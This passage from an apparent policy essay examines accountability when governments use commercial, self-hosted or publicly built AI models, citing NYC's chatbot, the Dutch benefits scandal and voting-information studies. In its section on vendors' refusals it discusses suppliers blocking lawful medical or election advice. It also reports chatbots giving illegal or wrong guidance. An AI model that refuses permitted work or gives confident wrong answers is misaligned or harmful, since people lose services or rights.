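Building models can also give governments skills that a comparison of yearly bills leaves out. Lu and colleagues call the growing cost of catching up when a country puts off learning to train models "capability debt". They recommend small early projects, such as test sets and pilot training runs, to keep the option of building open. Singapore's team trained its first SEA-LION models mainly to learn how. At the same $2 rate, the chip time was worth about $320,000. Nobody has calculated how much that experience saved.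 A government that wants the same benefit has to keep the people who learned, so it should include competitive salaries in the cost of building.

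## Does public control make a government's use of AI more accountable?

Public control gives a government more power over a model, but accountability, in Bovens's sense, requires the government to answer to a forum, such as a court or parliament, for how it uses that power. No published study appears to compare how accountable governments are when they use commercial, self-hosted or publicly built models. The evidence comes from reasoning about each arrangement and from cases in which public systems went wrong.

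Five tests make the idea easier to apply:

- Is an identifiable person or body responsible?
- Can the forum get the facts?
- Can the forum question the people responsible?
- Can someone who was harmed contest the result?
- Do consequences follow?

Bovens's definition covers all of these tests except contesting the result. That test matters because the person harmed is often not the forum that questions the official.

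### A wrong answer about a benefit

Suppose a widow asks a ministry's chatbot whether she can claim housing benefit. The chatbot answers that her savings are above the limit. The limit rose in January, so the answer is wrong, but she believes it and does not apply. The benefit is €250 a month, so after eight months she has lost €2,000.

| Test | Commercial API | Self-hosted open-weight model | Publicly built model |
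|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Ministry; supplier only as far as the contract goes | Ministry | Ministry, and perhaps the public developer |
| Facts | Ministry's records, plus what the supplier must hand over | Ministry's records and the exact model | The same, plus the training data if the developer publishes it |
| Questioning | Ministry's staff; supplier's staff if the forum has power over them | Ministry's staff | Ministry's and developer's staff |
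| Contesting | Depends on benefits law | Depends on benefits law | Depends on benefits law |
| Consequences | Correction, compensation, a claim against the supplier or a new supplier | Correction, compensation or a new model | Correction, compensation, or changes to the developer's budget or leadership |

The ministry is responsible in every column because it put the chatbot online. Frazier and Reddie warn that officials may try to blame AI for their own poor decisions, but the law can rule out that excuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A public developer does not necessarily share the blame. The consortium behind Portugal's Amália, for example, accepts none.

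The most important facts here are probably in the ministry's own records. An investigator would first check whether the search program had found an old page about the savings limit. If it had, the model repeated what it received, and neither the weights nor the training data would explain the error. If the program found the right page and the model misread it, the weights would be useful because the investigator could use them to rerun the question.

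Public ownership makes it easier for legislators to question a model's developers. A parliamentary committee can usually summon the head of a public laboratory, but it may be unable to summon engineers at a foreign company. Legislators may also be able to question private companies based in their own country, as France's National Assembly did with the chief executive of Mistral, which is based in Paris.

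The widow's position is weak under all three arrangements. The chatbot gave her information, not a formal decision, so she may have nothing to appeal. If the law lets her claim for wrong official advice, she has to prove what the chatbot told her, and the ministry cannot help if it keeps no record of conversations. Letting users save a dated copy of each answer would help her more than changing the model.

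### How far public oversight reaches

The argument for public control is that if the state builds a model, the powers citizens already have over public bodies cover its training. Information laws open public bodies' records, auditors examine their spending, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. A private developer can refuse to explain how it trained its model. Ciriello, Thow and Chen (2026) object in *Policymakers need sovereign AI, not commercial gadgets* that citizens cannot control how commercial systems are trained or whose interests they reflect. Sanders and colleagues likewise expect political oversight and public participation to produce more democratic models than an unregulated market would.

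New York City provides some evidence that public control makes a government's use of AI more accountable. A 2021 law requires city agencies to report the algorithms they use in decisions that affect the public. The latest register, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 86 tools at 19 agencies. The child welfare agency built its own program to predict which children are at risk of severe harm. The agency reports that it trained the program on about 815,000 records of investigations closed between 2012 and 2022, and describes how it tested the program. The entry for the city's business chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, lists the training data only as "proprietary to the vendor".

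But the law applies to the city's use of a tool, whoever owns it, so the city also had to disclose which commercial model the chatbot used. Agencies write their own entries, and an official told the city council in 2024 that the technology office could not independently verify all of them, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

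Public bodies can also face consequences for misusing a commercial model. Ciriello and colleagues describe a contractor in New South Wales who uploaded information about more than 2,000 residents to ChatGPT, which led to a formal investigation. Existing oversight therefore covers how a government uses a commercial model. Public ownership extends that oversight to how developers made the model, which is a real gain but smaller than supporters suggest.

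### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had all the usual forms of public oversight when its tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Between about 2005 and 2019, officials demanded that parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and many families fell deep into debt.

From 2013 the administration used its own risk-scoring program, which was not a language model, to choose applications for closer checks. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the program had unlawfully used applicants' nationality as a risk indicator. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the scores.

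The system did badly on most of the five tests for years. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families in 2017, but many of them waited years for redress. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions, and a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. It blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament and the courts, the forums that were supposed to hold them to account.

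The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister's party again won the most seats, and he led the next government. Voters choose between parties on many issues at once, so an election is a poor way to punish one failure. The data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million, which moved public money from one part of the state to another.

The scandal shows that a state can own a system and still keep it from scrutiny. A commercial system might not have been better, since a supplier's trade secrets could have given officials another reason to withhold the files. Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts from averaged incomes, supports the same conclusion. Ciriello and colleagues list Robodebt among the risks of relying on commercial providers, but the government devised and ran it.

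### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. In March 2024, journalists found that its answers indicated businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal.

Accounts differ on who built New York City's AI chatbot. In *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024), Offenhartz of the Associated Press writes that the city created it. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), it ran on Microsoft's AI service, and a co-founder of the software company Nuvalence said his firm had partnered with the city's small business department on it. The city's register lists Microsoft as the supplier of the model service and the consultancy EY as the contractor. EY has since acquired Nuvalence, which probably explains why the two sources name different firms.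 A commissioner told the council that city staff and a vendor maintained the chatbot together, according to citymeetings.nyc's *AI chatbot data collection and maintenance in MyCity* (2024).

These accounts are compatible. The city commissioned and ran the application, but contractors helped build it, and it used a model that OpenAI had trained and Microsoft hosted. Mushkani (2026), in *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, describes how such arrangements fragment accountability. The developer controls the weights and the contractor controls the instructions, which leaves the public body with answers it cannot trace.

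The register only partly solved this problem. Its previous edition, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), records an upgrade to GPT-4o during 2024. The entry does not give the date or name the earlier model, so a shopkeeper who got bad advice that spring could not tell from it which model had produced the advice.

Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, accepted that the chatbot had problems and promised to fix them. The city then added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The warning shifted the risk to business owners, who had come to the site for official information.

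Auditors had trouble getting information even from a public agency. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) covers MyCity, the portal that included the chatbot. The city had spent more than $100 million on MyCity and hired about 50 vendors. Auditors spent six months asking for planning documents and did not get adequate records.

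The two sides also disagreed about the chatbot's accuracy. The technology office put it above 95%. The comptroller recalculated the rate for August 2025 using all the questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The comptroller also noted that 50 of the 70 people who rated an answer that summer rated it negatively. The office instead calculated negative ratings as a share of all answers given, and got about 2%. Neither share is a good measure of accuracy, because people with a complaint are more likely to leave a rating, and an answer that nobody rated may still be wrong. Independent graders checking a random sample would have resolved the disagreement.

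A publicly built model might not have fixed the chatbot. In the comptroller's tests, the chatbot refused to answer a question about business waste and then answered the same question in detail. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. These faults persisted after the upgrade to GPT-4o, and they could have come from the search program, the filters or the instructions as easily as from the model.

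The technology office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations. The chatbot closed on February 4, 2026, 22 months after the first reports, because voters had elected a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings. A member of his transition team had read the press coverage and suggested closing it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Journalism, an audit and an election were therefore able to hold the government accountable for its use of a commercial model, though slowly and partly by luck.

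The City of New York (2026) has since announced in-house technology teams. These teams could improve accountability more than a city-owned model would, because staff who understand a system can explain it to an auditor. The technology office rejected the audit's findings but agreed that it needed more technical staff and fewer consultants.

### When a government shapes the model

A government that controls a model can also use it to favour itself. Lu and colleagues count control over "the values and knowledge embedded in the system" among the advantages of training from scratch. The same control would let a cabinet remove critical reporting from the training data or reward answers that praise its policies. It could also bias the model's answers without any training, for example by instructing it to describe a pension reform by its aims and leave out its costs. A citizen who read a single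 answer would probably not notice the bias.

Governments can also interfere with AI models they don't own. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require private services to uphold "core socialist values", and the US government can suspend a commercial model because of tests it designed itself. But government ownership makes interference easier to hide, since there is no outside supplier to object. If a company that sells one model to many countries retrained it to please one government, its other customers might also notice.

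Sanders and colleagues want to entrust public AI to democratic institutions that act "in good faith". A safeguard has to work even when the people in power do not act in good faith, so supporters of public AI often look to universities and public broadcasters as examples.

A well-protected public broadcaster is a separate legal body with several years of guaranteed funding, and ministers cannot give it editorial orders. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state may hold at most a third of the seats on the broadcaster ZDF's supervisory bodies. The board of a public AI model could have a similar limit. Such protections can fail easily. In 2016 a new Polish law let the treasury minister appoint the heads of public television and radio, and in 2025 the US Congress withdrew federal funding from public broadcasting. A legislative majority can change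 ordinary law, so protections are safer in a constitution that courts enforce.

Universities develop Apertus, which protects it from political orders but leaves voters with little influence over it. A parliament could reduce that problem by requiring the developers to explain their main choices to a committee every year, without giving the committee power to order changes. This would make the developers accountable without putting them under politicians' control.

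An independent developer cannot stop a ministry from adding its own slanted instructions. An outside body could look for them by asking matched questions about government and opposition policies, swapping the parties' names and comparing the answers. It would have to test the service citizens use, because testing the published model would miss the ministry's instructions.

### Vendors' refusals

Some people see a commercial supplier's power to refuse government requests as a useful restraint on the state, while others object that it gives an unelected company a veto. A refusal can prevent harm, whereas courts and auditors usually act after the harm is done.

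A supplier's refusal is not accountability under the five tests, because the supplier cannot make a minister explain the request and does not have to explain to voters why it refused one agency and served another. But a public refusal can alert forums that can demand such explanations, as Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense did. If the supplier refuses or agrees in private, parliament and the public have nothing to act on.

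The case for letting suppliers restrict a government's use of AI is stronger for secret uses such as surveillance, which a parliament may otherwise discover only years later. For ordinary services, the objection that this gives an unelected company a veto is more convincing. If a supplier's general policy on medical or election questions stops a health agency or election office from giving lawful advice, the public loses a service without being any better protected.

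Self-hosting weakens a developer's ability to block a government's use of AI or warn others about it, because an agency can retrain a downloaded model to carry out requests the developer would have refused. A government that moves sensitive work to its own models should therefore create another source of warning. The law could require it to notify a parliamentary committee before starting certain uses, and could protect engineers who report misuse.

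### Giving the public a say

Citizens can take part in governing AI without owning the model. Sanders and colleagues describe Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, which involve companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and ask ordinary people how AI should behave. Frazier and Reddie propose citizen panels that would compare commercial models with the public's reasoning.

Mushkani would let the public help write a model's instructions, or prompts. An agency would keep its standard prompts in a shared repository, which Mushkani calls a Prompt Commons, with a record of who wrote each one, what value it promotes and every later change. Mushkani describes three sets of rules:

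- In an open repository, any registered contributor can propose prompts, and moderators remove only spam and unsafe material.
- In a curated repository, maintainers review each prompt and make sure that different groups and areas are represented.
- In a repository with vetoes, designated community organisations can also block a prompt until a time-limited review has decided whether to accept, change or reject it.

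For a pilot in a large North American city, members of community groups, urban practitioners and others wrote 443 prompts, which Mushkani expanded to 3,317, mainly by paraphrasing. Mushkani then gave one commercial-style chat model, reached through an API, 50 short cases about street use. In each case, the model had to favour cars, propose a compromise, or favour walking, cycling and public transport. It chose a compromise in 24% of cases with a prompt from a single author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts from the collections. Twelve raters from six social groups also scored, on a seven-point scale, how acceptable the answers were to their group. The average was 4.35 for the single author's prompt, 4.92 for the curated collection and 5.48 for the collection with vetoes.

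The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the instructions. A city could therefore own its model and still leave important political choices to whichever contractor wrote the prompt. The size of the effect is less certain, because the pilot compared the repositories with a single author's wording and had only two raters per group. Mushkani also acknowledges that more compromise can blur responsibility and make advice less useful, for example in an emergency.

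Mushkani also reports that the average time to fix a harmful answer fell from 30.5 hours in the open repository to 5.6 hours in the one with vetoes. The incidents were synthetic and the times depend on assumptions about the workflow, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a real agency would respond. The pilot did not compare public with commercial models.

A prompt repository would help an auditor trace an answer to the exact instructions behind it. It would also let organised groups object to a prompt before an agency used it. However, well-funded groups could dominate this process, and publishing every prompt could help attackers. Mushkani suggests publishing the records of each prompt's authorship and changes while restricting access to the text of sensitive prompts.

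Ciriello and colleagues at the University of Sydney built a prototype policy tool for officials who work on trade and nutrition, and involved its users in the design. Germany's development agency GIZ supported the work. Trade agreements can limit what a government may do about public health, so misreading a clause could undermine a whole policy.

The team collected open-access, peer-reviewed research, chose it partly for its relevance to poorer countries and indexed each source by hand. The tool retrieves passages from this collection and links its answers to them. It presents several perspectives instead of recommending a policy. People from national governments, the United Nations and non-governmental organisations tested it on realistic questions in workshops and criticised the results.

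Ciriello and colleagues conclude that trustworthy policy AI depends more on institutions than on technology. They tried the tool on two platforms. The web-based platform was cheaper and easier to use than the locally run one but protected data less well. Both needed people to keep updating the evidence and checking for bias, and the available research was mostly in English. They report no measurements of the tool's accuracy or its effect on policy. The participants were policy professionals, so the people whose food and health the policies affect had no direct part in the workshops they describe.

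The prototype gives its users control over the evidence, but a model does not have to be public to allow this. Links to sources would help a parliamentary committee check a minister's claims if the ministry shared the answers. Still, this kind of participation does not make officials accountable unless they have to respond to what participants tell them.

### Who answers for wrong voting information?

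Citizens also ask commercial assistants about public services and elections without going through a government website. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven AI services on real voters' questions. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

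Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). An earlier study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), used a broader definition of error and found that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, and that 12% could mislead.

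In one of the errors, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could lose the chance to vote. The election office would not be responsible, because it did not provide the answer. The company would be the obvious one to blame, but the voter may have accepted terms that limit its liability, and compensation after election day would not restore the vote. Researchers outside the company can test the answers, but they cannot make the company explain an error or correct it before the deadline.

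This gap is wider than in the housing benefit case, where a ministry at least had to answer for its chatbot. Legislators could narrow it by requiring AI companies to send voting questions to official sources, name a contact for election offices, and correct reported errors within a day or two during a campaign. These duties would apply to the companies that most voters already use, and the state would not need its own model.

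An election office could also use a commercial or public model to run an assistant that answers only from the office's own web pages, and accept responsibility for the assistant's errors. But many voters would never find it. In a study of nearly 1,000 answers from AI platforms, the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that the platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.
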